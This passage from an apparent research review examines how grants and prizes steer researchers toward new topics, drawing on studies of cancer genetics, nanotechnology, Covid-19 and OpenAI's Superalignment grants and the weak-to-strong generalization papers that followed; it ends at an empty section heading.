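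Researchers can also respond to a call by relabelling their existing work, which takes less effort than switching topics. In *How Competition for Funding Impacts Scientific Practice*, researchers from several countries and disciplines described tailoring their topics and methods to what they thought would win money. One said that scientists sometimes write large proposals to generate income and spend only a small part of it on the work that interests them. These researchers chose to raise the matter, so their comments don't show how common the practice is. But the harder it is to switch topics, the more tempting relabelling becomes. If established researchers suddenly publish a lot on a newly funded topic, the first thing to check is how different those papers are from their previous ones.

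### Are alignment researchers cheaper to move?

Students and recent graduates seem the most likely exception to Myers's findings. A student has no laboratory to abandon and few established projects to drop. Myers's elasticity also concerns proportional changes, and a few months of salary and computing that a professor might hardly notice could be many times what a student currently controls. This is conjecture, though, because it extrapolates from scientists who apply for grants of nearly $2 million.

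The evidence on early careers in other fields is less encouraging. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that applicants to doctoral programs face a penalty for changing discipline, even before they have much expertise or reputation to lose. Those who got in were less likely to graduate than other students and no more likely to produce exceptional work. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* reports that more productive scientists switched topics less than their peers during the first twelve years of their careers and more afterward. That is only a correlation, and the study suggests that some young scientists may switch because their first topic was going badly.

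A computer science student who takes up scalable oversight usually stays in her discipline, so her penalty is probably smaller than these applicants'. The admissions study also gives suggestive evidence that a recommendation from someone who publishes in the new field removed about three-quarters of the penalty at admission. If mentors have a similar effect in alignment, a fellowship that supplies one could move people for less money than a grant alone. In 2019 Myers wrote that he knew of no grant meant simply to let scientists change their laboratory's focus. Alignment fellowships come fairly close to such a grant, since they pay for a few months of learning.

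The argument from cheap experiments is also untested. The computing allowance for Anthropic's fellows is not small, and some alignment experiments would need much more. It matters more whether a researcher can use the same resources on her next topic. She can use computing time for debate one month and interpretability the next, and reuse much of the code for training language models. A biologist who has spent $100,000 on a specialised instrument may not be able to use it for a new topic. This difference is a good reason to expect lower switching costs in alignment, but a funder can't infer from it how much lower they are.

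Transferable skills could make the biggest difference to whether researchers move. Myers found that scientists whose work was already close to the topic of a funding request were far more likely to apply. Ordinary machine-learning researchers may be similarly close to alignment, but this is conjecture. It is plausible for a call for experiments on language models, and much less so for mathematical work such as agent foundations. Salaries may work against the funder, because people with machine-learning skills can often earn a lot in industry and an ordinary grant may not match that.

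A funder could test the conjecture with Myers's method by scoring how similar its call is to the earlier papers of applicants and of comparable researchers who didn't apply. It could also vary the size of awards across similar topics to see how much of the response is due to money. If many machine-learning researchers turn out to be very close to the topic, even a small program could fill it, so the funder should set a cap before announcing the call.

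## How prizes and prestigious grants attract researchers beyond the money

Myers estimated how much grant money it takes to draw a scientist toward a new topic. A prize or prestigious grant can also attract people it never pays, because it makes the topic look important or promising. This signal effect is hard to measure in a grant program, because the funder announces the topic and offers the money at the same time. It is easier to separate from the effect of money with prizes, because any money goes to the winner and other researchers only learn of the award.

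### Growth after a prize

Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021), in *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, studied 2,900 awards of 405 prizes between 1970 and 2007. The prizes, all listed on Wikipedia, ranged from the Turing Award to hundreds of lesser-known ones. They linked each award to every topic on which its winner had published at least ten papers. This gave 11,539 topics in 19 disciplines that they could match, or about four for each award.

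They compared each topic with five others in its discipline that had no prize. In each of the ten years before the prize, the two groups had statistically indistinguishable numbers of papers, citations, new entrants, continuing researchers and star scientists (the most-cited 5% of a discipline). The leading researchers in the two groups also had similar citation counts.

The prizewinning topics began to outgrow the matched topics the year after the prize. Five years later they were 17 to 30% ahead, depending on the measure, and after ten years they were 25 to 55% ahead. By then they had about 40% more papers a year than the matched topics, 33% more citations, 37% more new entrants, 47% more star scientists and 55% more researchers who kept publishing on the topic. These are averages, and 40% of the prizewinning topics did not outgrow their own matches.

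About 46% of the new entrants were publishing their first paper. That alone doesn't show that beginners respond more to prizes, since any growing topic needs new people.

Entering a topic also took much less here than in Myers's study, because a scientist's first paper on the topic was enough to count her as an entrant. A scientist who would want four times the funding to change direction might still write one paper on the side. She might also relabel a paper she was already writing, which could raise the count because Jin and colleagues used a database that assigned papers to topics by their text.

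### Were the grants or the committee's foresight responsible?

Jin and colleagues tested whether prizewinning topics grew because they attracted more grants, using 2,853 topics that had NIH funding between 1985 and 2005. They found five new matches for each topic, then repeated the comparison using only matches that also had NIH funding. The prizewinning topics outgrew their matches from the first year, even though they had the same NIH funding or slightly less before the prize and their funding stayed roughly flat afterwards.

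This makes NIH grants an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't account for money from universities, companies and charities. If a topic gains researchers while its grants stay level, each of them has less grant money on average. A funding program that works mainly through the signal it sends could therefore attract researchers whom nobody has planned to fund.

Growth was larger when a prize came with money, but it mattered more that the prize was specific to one discipline and that it rewarded recent work. For citations, the growth gap was 1.9% larger for prizes with money, 5.3% larger for discipline-specific prizes, and 14.6% larger with a one-standard-deviation increase in how recent the work was.

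In Physics World's *Scientific fields that are awarded prizes see subsequent research boon, finds study*, Uzzi said that a prize creates "the perception that it is a growth area". A prize for work done ten years earlier may instead suggest that the best opportunities are gone. A steering program resembles the prizes with the largest effects because it usually targets one field and concerns current work. But every prizewinning topic had a researcher with at least ten papers on it, and a neglected problem may have no such researcher to show that progress is possible.

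In that interview, Uzzi also said that prizes drive science in the way people usually think money does. In the paper, Jin and colleagues are more careful and describe their tests as non-causal, because committees don't award prizes at random. Committee members are experts who may hear about a new method or a striking result before it has affected the number of papers.

A committee's foresight could account for the whole gap, even if the prize had no effect. Suppose that one in five topics with the same ten-year record is about to triple in size, and the others will stay as they are. Topics matched on their record alone will then grow to 1.4 times their present size on average. If 48% of the committee's choices are about to triple, its choices will grow to 1.96 times their present size on average, which is 40% more than the matched topics.

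The timing makes foresight alone a somewhat less likely explanation, because committees would have had to choose many of their topics within about a year of a takeoff. The flat NIH funding is also slight evidence against it, since NIH reviewers are experts too and don't seem to have seen the growth coming. But a committee that rewards recent work is more likely to pick a topic just as it takes off, so foresight could explain why prizes for recent work had the largest effects. Settling the matter would take something like a committee that chose by lot between equally promising topics.

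### Keeping away from the winner

A prize can also draw attention away from work very similar to the winner's. In *Status Spillovers*, Reschke, Azoulay and Stuart (2018) studied what happened to such work after scientists were appointed to the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), one of the highest honours for a mid-career American life scientist. For 393 scientists appointed between 1984 and 2003, they used the same PubMed algorithm as Myers to find earlier papers by other people that closely resembled the scientists' own. They paired each of these 23,336 papers with an unrelated paper from the same journal issue.

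Citations to the two groups followed almost the same trend until the appointment. Afterwards, the neighbouring papers received about 7% fewer citations a year than they otherwise would have, and they never recovered. The loss was largest for recent papers, and papers at least seven years old at the time of the award lost no citations.

The winners probably didn't collect all the missing citations. *Matthew* (Azoulay, Stuart and Wang, 2014) found that an HHMI appointment gave the winner's earlier papers only a small and brief boost. Reschke and colleagues suggest that researchers also left the area to the winner. Papers in the same small area cited the neighbouring papers about a fifth less, while papers outside it cited them only about 5% less. Papers that cited them also had slightly less in common with them than before. This evidence is suggestive, because Reschke and colleagues infer researchers'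 motives from where the citations came from.

These findings are compatible with those of Jin and colleagues, who counted new work across whole topics rather than citations to old papers in a small part of one. For example, after a prize for one method of running debates between AI systems, more people might start researching debate while fewer work on that method or cite its rivals.

The effect also reversed in obscure fields, those in the bottom 20 to 30% for citations or journal standing, where papers close to the winner's gained citations after the award. These fields are the nearest case to a neglected alignment problem. Azoulay and colleagues similarly found a larger boost for the winner's own papers when their quality was uncertain. Readers seem to give an award more weight when they have little other evidence of quality, as the cascade model would predict.

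### Certificates and prototypes

A grant might help its winner by convincing others of her quality or by paying for her work. Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, tried to separate these effects by studying small energy firms that had applied for research grants from the US Department of Energy. The first grant, of up to $150,000, paid for about nine months of early testing.

The method relies on how the department chose winners. According to *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy and Fossil Energy SBIR Programs* (Howell, 2019), officials ranked the applicants in each competition without knowing how many would get an award. Competitions averaged 11 applicants and 1.7 awards. The firms just above and just below the cutoff were similar before the award, so later differences between them can be attributed to the grant.

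In an earlier version of the study, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014), winning a grant raised a firm's chance of later getting venture capital from 10% to 19%. The grants seem to have worked by paying for prototypes that firms could show investors. Howell concluded that the effect probably didn't come from investors treating the award as a certificate.

In *The effects of R&D grants*, Santoleri and colleagues tested this more directly, because some European firms received an official stamp of quality without any money. The stamp alone did not improve the firms' results.

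Certification may matter more in other settings, but it is easy to confuse with other effects. Howell (2017) also studied 87 competitions for new businesses and found that winning a round helped most when a venture finished just above the cutoff and got no cash. She attributed this to certification in one version of the paper, but in another, *Learning from Feedback* (2017), she called the benefits of winning inconsistent with certification and stressed what entrants learn from their results.

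None of these comparisons can measure the effect of a steering program's signal about a topic, because both winners and losers saw the announcement. Howell's results are good evidence that a grant's money matters to the firm that gets it, but they don't show much about whether the announcement drew other people to the topic.

### Who reads an alignment program's signal

The University of Oxford's engineering department announced in *Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research* (2024) that it had won one of OpenAI's Superalignment grants. The grant would support a doctoral student whose research agenda formed the core of the proposal.

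A student elsewhere who reads this may infer that beginners in alignment can use their own ideas to win money and attract good supervisors. She may also infer, with much less reason, that the field will have jobs when she graduates, even though OpenAI sponsored its graduate fellowships for only one year.

Supervisors may see the same news as evidence that alignment is respectable. A supervisor doesn't have to believe in a topic to let a student work on it, as long as she thinks it won't damage the student's career. Her decision may have more effect than any one student's, since she can let new students work on the topic every year and will probably still be there after the program ends.

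Conference reviewers may infer from a prize or prestigious grant that a question is timely, and accept papers they would once have considered out of place. This could remove one barrier that has kept researchers away from a neglected problem. But if reviewers favour abstracts written in the funder's terms, they also reward researchers for relabelling their existing work.

When a leading company announces a program, some funders may take its interest as evidence that the topic is promising and add their own money. If each new funder treats all the earlier ones as independent judges, a cascade forms among funders too. Other funders may decide that the topic is no longer neglected and spend their money elsewhere. The program would then add less to the topic's total funding than its budget suggests, and the people it attracted would depend more heavily on a single funder.

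These readers can safely infer only that one funder thought, at the time, that the topic deserved more people than it had. If the funder has good private reasons for thinking so, publishing them would help more than advertising the program's prestige, because readers could then judge the argument themselves instead of guessing at it from the size of the budget.

Prestige also grows with the number of people a program rejects. The University of Oxford announcement cites an acceptance rate below 2% as a sign of the quality of the department's research. If more people apply to a program and the number of awards stays the same, winning becomes more valuable, which may attract still more applicants next time.

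### More than fifty applications for each award

A funder that accepts less than 2% of applications rejects more than 49 for every one it funds. The energy competitions that Howell studied had between five and six rejections per award.

In its guidance for applicants, *Do you have any advice for my grant application?*, OpenAI predicted a lot of applications and asked people to describe concretely what they planned to work on. So the people it turned away had also written plans for some alignment research.

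With 49 rejections per award, unfunded projects would match funded ones in number if just one rejected project in 49 went ahead. If one in ten went ahead, there would be about five unfunded projects for each funded one. A funder that had counted only its own awards when deciding how many people the topic could use would then have underestimated the number of projects by a factor of almost six.

Capping the number of awards could even strengthen the signal. A funder that made half as many awards would reject slightly more of the same applicants, so its grants would look more prestigious.

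Rejection at these odds also gives applicants little reason to give up. Suppose that 10% of proposals are excellent and only excellent ones win, but the funder can support just 2% of all proposals. An excellent proposal then has a 20% chance of winning. An applicant who gave her proposal a 10% chance of being excellent should lower that only to about 8% after a rejection. If the funder had instead supported half of all proposals, including every excellent one, she would know that hers was not excellent.

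A highly selective funder could tell applicants where they ranked. In *Learning from Feedback*, Howell compared losers in competitions that revealed their ranking with losers in competitions that didn't, and found that negative feedback had a large effect. Knowing their rank might help weaker applicants for alignment grants to drop a project and stronger ones to look for money elsewhere.

Fifty applications do not necessarily mean 50 potential entrants to one topic. The acceptance rate comes from a winner's announcement, and winners have a motive to stress how hard it was to win. One person may submit several applications, and several people may share one. The applications also covered different parts of alignment. The Oxford team, for instance, proposed to use interpretability.

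A proposal may also show very little commitment. OpenAI asked for short applications, whereas Howell reports that an application to the energy program could take one or two employees two months of full-time work. Someone who spent an evening on a proposal may never think about it again. Some of the applicants who did go ahead would have done the same work without the program, so the program did not attract them.

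The acceptance rate therefore doesn't show how many rejected applicants went on to do the work they had proposed, which is the most important question. OpenAI could investigate this by comparing the rejected proposals with what the applicants published before and after applying, and with the work of similar researchers who never applied. An outside researcher would need the list of rejected applicants, which funders may be reluctant to share. The Department of Energy kept its list confidential, and Howell could use it only because she had become an unpaid employee of the department.

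## Research surges in other sciences

Studies of grants and prizes can show how many people moved to a topic, but they give little detail about why people came or what they did there. Histories of particular fields supply some of that detail. Cancer genetics, nanotechnology and Covid-19 research all grew very quickly with a lot of public money, but the order of events often suggests that the funders did not cause the surge.

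### Cancer genetics

Until the mid-1970s, molecular biologists did little cancer research. They worked mostly on simple organisms such as bacteria, because they had no way to manipulate the DNA of human cells. *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research* (Fujimura, 1988) uses interviews and laboratory observation to describe how this changed. In 1973, molecular biologists joined DNA from a simple organism to DNA from a complex one. By 1977, they could copy foreign genes inside bacteria and read DNA sequences much faster than before.

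At first only specialists could use these methods well. Fujimura argues that the surge depended on standard techniques, meaning recipes, ready-made materials and machines that take the place of an expert's judgement. By 1982 the Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory had published a manual of recipes, companies were selling the necessary enzymes by mail order, and an automated DNA synthesizer was on the market. Walter Gilbert, who helped invent one of the sequencing methods, tested how easy sequencing was by giving the job to a student who had never done it, and the student sequenced about 1,000 bases in seven months. By 1986, machines were doing work that had once been enough for a thesis.

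The techniques let researchers manipulate genes, and the oncogene theory helped them choose which ones by proposing that certain normal genes can turn into cancer genes. Fujimura calls the theory and the techniques together a package, and she thinks it spread because it gave researchers "doable" problems. A laboratory could study such a problem with the new methods, using equipment it already had or could get cheaply, and could expect funders and colleagues to care about the answer. One researcher described his work as a series of obvious steps: identify a protein, clone its gene, then sequence the gene.

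No single steering program launched this work. Instead, the National Cancer Institute, the part of the NIH that funds most cancer research, gave a growing share of its basic research money to molecular biology from 1978 onward. It had tried steering earlier, when it set up the Viral Cancer Program in 1964 on the premise that viruses cause many human cancers, and by its director's account the program cost almost $1 billion. A review committee severely criticised the program in 1974, and the institute broke it up in 1980.

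Many of the virus researchers then moved to oncogenes. They had found viral genes that caused tumors in laboratory animals, but their sponsors wanted results on human cancer, and the new theory offered a way to get them. Molecular biologists joined because oncogene research gave them a way into a large, well-funded field. Students followed for the money, the job prospects and the quick results. One who had switched from immunology told Fujimura that his professor had advised him, "There's the funding, go for it." Some established researchers added oncogenes to their existing work. One, who studied how radiation affects cells, sent a student to a nearby laboratory to learn the DNA techniques, then used them to test whether radiation acted on oncogenes.

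The NIH counted 54 oncogene projects worth $5.5 million in 1983, and 648 worth $103.2 million in 1987. Funding grew nearly nineteenfold in those four years, but the NIH only created the category in 1983, so some of the later projects may be work that its staff would previously have filed under another heading. NIH funding for genetic manipulation in cancer research, which has a longer record, grew about twelvefold between 1977 and 1987, so the surge was clearly real even if the oncogene figures exaggerate it.

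Most oncogene researchers published between two and fifteen papers a year. A senior scientist complained to Fujimura that beginners needed fast data to win grants, so each added a small piece to a crowded area and avoided the fundamental problems. He was in effect describing overshoot, though nearly everyone else she interviewed was excited by the new questions. Other cancer research also lost money. The institute's director, Vincent DeVita, said in 1983 that it had cut chemotherapy funding by about 30% in six years. He gave scientific reasons for the cut, but he also expected little or no budget growth, so more money for oncogenes had to come largely from other research.

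According to Fujimura, by 1984 people were joining mainly because so many others had. By then the field also had its own jobs, suppliers, companies and trained staff, so it no longer depended on initial enthusiasm. Her interviews ended in 1986, too early to judge whether the last people to join would have done more good elsewhere.

### Nanotechnology

Nanotechnology is work on matter at scales of roughly 1 to 100 nanometers, where a material can behave differently both from its individual atoms and from a larger piece of the same substance. The US National Science Foundation began an initiative on nanoparticles in 1991, according to *Global nanotechnology development from 1991 to 2012* (Chen, 2013). The much larger National Nanotechnology Initiative followed in 2000, and Congress had given it about $20 billion by fiscal year 2015. The Congressional Research Service calls the initiative the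 world's first national nanotechnology program, and its briefing for members of Congress, *Nanotechnology* (2015), reports that more than 60 other countries set up similar programs.

It is hard to tell who moved into nanotechnology, because the field is defined by size and not by any particular question or method. A chemist who had spent her career on very small catalyst particles was already doing nanotechnology and only had to start using the word. By contrast, a laboratory that took up oncogenes had to learn to clone genes, so outsiders could see the change.

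In the news article *nano a gigantic label* (2003), Eric Drexler, the founder of a nanotechnology think tank, called nanotechnology "little more than a marketing term" and said scientists were applying it to work they had been doing for decades. Congress had just earmarked $2.4 billion for the initiative and South Korea had announced a $2 billion program, so researchers had a motive to relabel their work. But Drexler also had a stake in what the word meant, and no measurement backed his claim.

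Counts of nanotechnology papers usually rely on keywords, which can't separate new work from old work under a new name. Telling them apart would require two counts, one of papers that use the word "nano" and one of papers that report nanoscale work, whatever they call it. Suppose that before a program starts, researchers publish 1,000 papers a year on nanoscale work, and 100 of them use the word. Five years later they publish 1,500, and 1,200 use it. A keyword search would show twelvefold growth, or 1,100 extra papers. But only 500 of those reflect an increase in research, and the other 600 reflect a change of vocabulary.

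The second count would have to use the sizes that researchers reported in the body of each paper, not in its title and abstract. Without such figures, we can't tell whether Drexler is right about most nanotechnology research or only a small part of it.

The American nanotechnology program was still large in 2015, when the president requested another $1.5 billion. Several other countries appear to have dropped their central programs, though their researchers may have carried on. In Soft Machines' *The irresistible rise of nano-gizmology*, a blogger imagined that the funding had dried up and that the word "nano" had begun to doom grant applications. His first reaction was that nothing would change, because scientists would just relabel their work again.

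If so, a program that attracts mostly relabelled work will leave few researchers stranded when it ends, because most of those it funded never changed what they worked on. The money may still have paid for good chemistry, but it won't have redirected much research.

### Covid-19

Scientists could see in early 2020, without prompting from funders, that an unknown virus was important, and money soon followed. By the end of June 2021, funders had committed about $14 billion directly to Covid-19 research and $173 billion to vaccines and treatments. Ioannidis, Salholz-Hillel and colleagues (2021) suggest in *The rapid, massive growth of COVID-19 authors in the scientific literature* that this money may have been an additional attraction, which seems about right because many scientists were already moving into the field.

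In 2020, 245,222 established scientists published on Covid-19. The most that HIV/AIDS research had ever gained in a year was 17,968. By August 2021, 9.3% of active scientists with at least five full papers had published on Covid-19, including at least a few in each of 174 subfields. Three years later the share was 16.9%, according to *Covidization and decovidization of the scientific literature and scientific workforce* (Ioannidis, Collins and colleagues, 2024).

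A scientist needed only one paper to be counted in these figures, so they greatly overstate how many people changed direction. About 720,000 people had published on Covid-19 by August 2021, but fewer than 10,000 had published ten or more items. For 28% of the established authors, most of their Covid-19 work fell outside the three subfields in which they had published most. An expert on solar cells, for instance, wrote about how the disease spread among healthcare workers.

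The surge in Covid-19 research earned a few scientists very large numbers of citations. *Massive covidization of research citations and the citation elite* (Ioannidis, Bendavid and colleagues, 2022) found that Covid-19 accounted for 4% of the papers published between January 2020 and August 2021 but 20% of the citations to papers from that period. It was the subject of 98 of the 100 most-cited papers. During those months, 110 scientists received at least 10,000 citations each for new work on Covid-19, and nobody received that many for new work on anything else. Most of the 110 were in China, where researchers had described the first patients.

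A scientist who judged her prospects in Covid-19 research by the average number of citations would have been far too optimistic, because a typical paper received far fewer. *How COVID-19 affected academic publishing*, an analysis of 17 million papers, reports that journal articles on Covid-19 received an average of 16 citations, compared with 4 for other articles from the same period. But about 36% of the Covid-19 articles received none.

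Citations were also a poor guide to quality. *Scientific quality of COVID-19 and SARS CoV-2 publications* compared 13 original Covid-19 papers in leading medical journals with 52 papers on other subjects, all from March and April 2020. By late May, the Covid-19 papers had a median of 149 citations and the others had 3. But Ioannidis and colleagues report that other investigators found Covid-19 papers in the most influential journals had weaker designs than other papers in the same journals.

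The wider literature may have been worse. In their 2021 paper, Ioannidis and colleagues cite more than a dozen surveys that consistently found many low-quality studies, and they suggest that such work may make up the large majority of Covid-19 research. They did not assess quality themselves, and the surveys don't cover every field. Ioannidis also appears in his own list of the 40 scientists with the most influential Covid-19 papers, so he wasn't a detached observer.

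It is much less clear what research Covid-19 displaced. Ioannidis and colleagues say they can't tell whether scientists dropped their earlier work or continued it alongside their Covid-19 research. Lockdowns also halted some projects, so a fall in other research wouldn't necessarily mean that scientists had switched to Covid-19. In the comparison of leading medical journals, papers on other subjects received a median of 2.5 citations a month, compared with 4 for papers from the year before. Covid-19 might have drawn attention away from them, but the difference was not statistically significant.

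Lockdowns also complicate any claim of overshoot. A biologist who couldn't enter her laboratory may have given up very little to write a mediocre paper about Covid-19. The loss would have been greater if she had neglected a working experiment to write it, or if it had taken reviewers' time away from better papers.

Publishing on Covid-19 then slowed, though less than the pandemic did. Ioannidis, Collins and colleagues found in *Massive covidization and subsequent decovidization of the scientific literature* that Covid-19's share of all papers fell 60%, from a peak of 4.7% in September 2021 to 1.9% by July 2024. Recorded deaths had already fallen more than 95% from their last peak by summer 2023. The reward for work on Covid-19, measured in citations, fell more than its share of papers. Among papers published since the start of 2020, work on Covid-19 received 37% of citations in April 2020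 but only 3% by mid-2024.

This lag resembles the delayed feedback in the cobweb model, although the disease's long-term effects gave some researchers good reason to continue. More than 125,000 established scientists had received over half of their career citations for Covid-19 papers. Some of them may become stranded if interest keeps falling, but the counts don't show what they are working on now.

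### Did the money come first?

In cancer genetics, the techniques came before most of the money. Molecular biologists had the main methods by 1977 and had made them standard by 1980, while the largest recorded increases in oncogene funding came after 1983. But the National Cancer Institute was already shifting money toward molecular biology in 1978, while the methods were still becoming standard. The funding probably made the surge faster and larger, especially among students like the one who had switched from immunology.

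The Viral Cancer Program roughly shows what money could do without the package. The institute spent heavily on cancer viruses for well over a decade, mostly before the new techniques became standard. This spending built a substantial field, but its researchers struggled to show any benefit for human cancer. The viral genes they had found became far more useful once other scientists could look for related genes in human cells. DeVita said that this knowledge had been worth the cost, although he was defending his own institute's spending. The program's money did help to create the opportunity, though not in a way anyone had planned.

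The surge in Covid-19 research clearly followed the outbreak. Smaller epidemics have had similar effects. The number of active authors peaked in 2011 for H1N1 influenza, two years after its outbreak, and in 2016 for Ebola, two years after the West African epidemic began. Tuberculosis has killed far more people than Covid-19, but it never had more than about 28,000 active authors in a year. Scientists seem to respond more to a sudden change in a problem than to its size. Neglected research problems are often more like tuberculosis, because they can be important for years without an event that draws researchers in.

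Nanotechnology is the best candidate for a surge that funding started, but it is also the case where we know least about how much the research changed. The National Science Foundation was funding nanoparticle work nine years before the national initiative, and if Drexler was right, much of the science was even older. The initiative may have started a surge in the use of the word "nanotechnology" and only amplified research that was already under way.

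Money and techniques make each other more effective, so asking which one caused a surge can be misleading. Suppose 40 researchers are interested in a topic, and their costs of switching to it are spread evenly from 0 to 20 units. Offering each of them a grant of 5 units covers the cost for ten. If standard tools halve everyone's costs, the same grant covers twenty. The extra ten switch only if they have both the tools and the grant.

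This gives a funder a reason to find out why a topic is neglected before paying people to work on it. If every newcomer has to spend a year building her own methods, shared tools may attract more people than larger grants would. Oncogene researchers shared their probes, pieces of DNA used to find particular genes, with other laboratories. Demand was so high that one laboratory had a technician making and mailing them full-time, until it handed its stocks to a non-profit supplier. Shared tools won't remove the pivot penalty entirely, because a newcomer still lacks years of experience in the field. Once these tools exist, a grant program that used to attract too few people may also attract too many.

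### The programs nobody wrote about

Fujimura chose to study oncogenes because they had become a bandwagon, and this preference for dramatic cases can make surges look much more common than they are. Suppose that 100 steering programs run and 5 of them produce a surge. If historians write about all 5 but only 2 of the other 95, surges will appear in 5 of the 7 published cases, or 71%, when the true rate is 5%.

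The same problem affects the argument about standard techniques. Even if all 5 surges in this example had good tools, 60 of the programs that attracted hardly anyone might have had them too. Tools might then be necessary for a surge, but a program with them would produce one only about 8% of the time. Fujimura herself says it is an open question whether packages matter this much in other bandwagons.

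Interviews can also make people's reasons for joining a field look tidier than they were. People may remember being drawn by the ideas if the field later flourished, or only by the money if it collapsed. Fujimura avoided some of this by interviewing people while the oncogene bandwagon was still growing.

A better study would start from a list of programs drawn up before anyone knew the results. The NIH's requests for applications would work, because the agency keeps records even of those that few scientists answered. A researcher could take every request from a given year, note whether standard techniques for the topic already existed, and follow all the topics for a decade. She could then compare topics that had money and tools with topics that had only money, including the ones that never grew.

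## Weak-to-strong generalization after the Superalignment grants

OpenAI introduced weak-to-strong generalization and announced $10 million in Superalignment grants on the same day in December 2023. Dozens of papers on the technique followed, so this is a rare chance to look for a research fashion in alignment itself.

### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

Companies train AI assistants partly by having people rate their answers, which works only if the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. OpenAI gives the example of a future system that writes a million lines of complicated code. Nobody could reliably check that code, so even expert raters would be weak supervisors of a stronger system. No such system existed to test, so Burns and his co-authors used an analogy, with a small language model in place of the human and a large one in place of the future system.

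1. They trained a small model on a task using correct answers, then had it label new examples. It got some of them wrong.
2. They trained a large model, the student, on those labels, mistakes included.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its score is the ceiling, an estimate of the best the large model can do.

They then calculated the performance gap recovered (PGR):

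PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the weak supervisor gets 60% of the test questions right, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has recovered 10 of the 20 points between supervisor and ceiling, so PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 1 means the weak labels worked as well as correct ones. A PGR of 0 means the student only matched its supervisor, and a negative PGR means it did worse.

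A model that imitated its supervisor perfectly would copy all the supervisor's mistakes, so its PGR would be 0. OpenAI's explanation for PGRs above 0 is that a large model has already learned a lot about the task from its earlier training on text, and the labels only have to bring that out. OpenAI called this result weak-to-strong generalization.

With GPT-4 as the student and a supervisor about as capable as GPT-2, PGR was typically about 0.5 on a large set of language tasks. Adding a term to the training objective that mixes the student's own best guess into each label raised it to nearly 0.8. If the supervisor puts a 40% probability on an answer being correct, and the student's best guess is that it is correct, an equal mix gives a training target of 70%. Training then pushes the student less strongly to copy what may be a mistake. The method did not work everywhere, and results were particularly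 poor on the data OpenAI uses to train a model to predict which ChatGPT answers people prefer.

OpenAI also described two ways the experiment may be easier than the real problem. A future system will probably have learned a lot about how people behave, so it may imitate human errors more readily than today's students imitate a small model's errors. Today's students were also trained on plenty of text by people who could do the tasks well, and such text may not exist for tasks beyond human ability.

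### What the grants offered

OpenAI listed weak-to-strong generalization first among the program's topics, followed by interpretability and scalable oversight. It also invited work on honesty, adversarial robustness, ways of testing AI systems, and whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer.

Academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers could apply for $100,000 to $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half of it a stipend and half for computing and research costs. OpenAI hoped to pay the computing money directly to them, so that students rather than their universities would decide how to use it. Applicants did not need experience in alignment. Applications closed on 18 February 2024, and OpenAI promised answers within four weeks. It asked winners for a brief email each quarter and expected them to make their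 results public.

OpenAI ran the program in partnership with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, but did not give his share of the cost in its announcement. A commenter under a post by Yadav on the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that at least half the money came from Schmidt's philanthropic organisation, Schmidt Futures, but nothing else confirms this.

At these award sizes, $10 million would pay for between five and 100 grants across at least seven research directions. Weak-to-strong generalization can't have received many of them.

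The awards that universities announced covered a mix of topics. The University of Oxford won its grant for interpretability. The University of Virginia's *UVA professor receives OpenAI grant inform next generation AI systems* describes a $200,000 project by Yu Meng that includes comparing training data from humans with training data from AI, which is close to weak-to-strong generalization but not the same. Washington University in St. Louis' *OpenAI awards grant to improve machine learning models* describes the clearest match, a $133,000 OpenAI award to Chien-Ju Ho for work on weak supervision. That award may have been part of the same program.

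### Counting the papers that followed

Nobody seems to have published a count of the follow-up papers, so we have to rely on indirect measures such as citations. AMiner, an index of research papers, listed 267 citations of OpenAI's paper around mid-2025. That is a lot for a paper eighteen months old, but many papers cite a well-known result in one sentence and then study something else.

Counting the follow-ups discussed in the survey sections of later papers gives a smaller and more relevant number. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes "a surge of research" on the topic and discusses 30 follow-ups, of which 9 were published in 2024, 20 in 2025 and 1 in 2026.

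The list is incomplete because Yao and colleagues chose papers relevant to their own, which is mainly theoretical. They also wrote in the first half of 2026, so they could include little from that year. Publication dates also lag behind the research. For example, the bibliography dates OpenAI's original paper to 2024, although it came out in December 2023. At least seven more papers on the topic have appeared since June 2026, so the work hasn't stopped.

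The rise from 9 papers to 20 happened while safety research as a whole was also growing quickly. By Silva's classification, the number of safety papers at ten conferences rose from 160 in 2023 to 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-ups discussed by Yao and colleagues | 9 | 20 | 2.2 times |
| Safety papers at ten conferences (Silva) | 580 | 1,282 | 2.2 times |
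| All papers at the same conferences (Silva) | 14,513 | 20,160 | 1.4 times |

So follow-ups to OpenAI's paper grew faster than the conferences but no faster than safety research in general. The match with safety research is partly luck, because counts as small as 9 and 20 are consistent with true growth of anywhere from almost nothing to nearly fivefold. The two sources also count different things. Yao and colleagues include papers from outside the ten conferences, and Silva's scheme has no category for weak-to-strong generalization. The closest category is scalable oversight, which has 113 papers over six years. Follow-ups from 2024 and 2025 would make up about a quarter of those papers if all of them were included.

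The table also leaves out the first year, when the topic went from no papers to several. That jump is partly an effect of the name. OpenAI coined the term in December 2023, so a search for it will find nothing earlier, even though a good deal of similar work existed. OpenAI's paper describes the problem as a special kind of weakly supervised learning, in which researchers train models on unreliable labels. It also cites studies from 2018 and 2020 in which the student was at least as capable as its teacher, although those students also had correct answers to learn from.

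A researcher in any of these areas could easily have relabelled a paper as weak-to-strong generalization. One way to check is to see whether a follow-up trains a strong model on a weaker model's labels. Lang, Huang and Li (2026) do this in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They borrow a technique from semi-supervised learning, an older field that uses a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones, but they use it in OpenAI's experiment, so at least this paper is not just older work under a new name. Nobody has applied the same check to the whole literature.

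### Who paid for them

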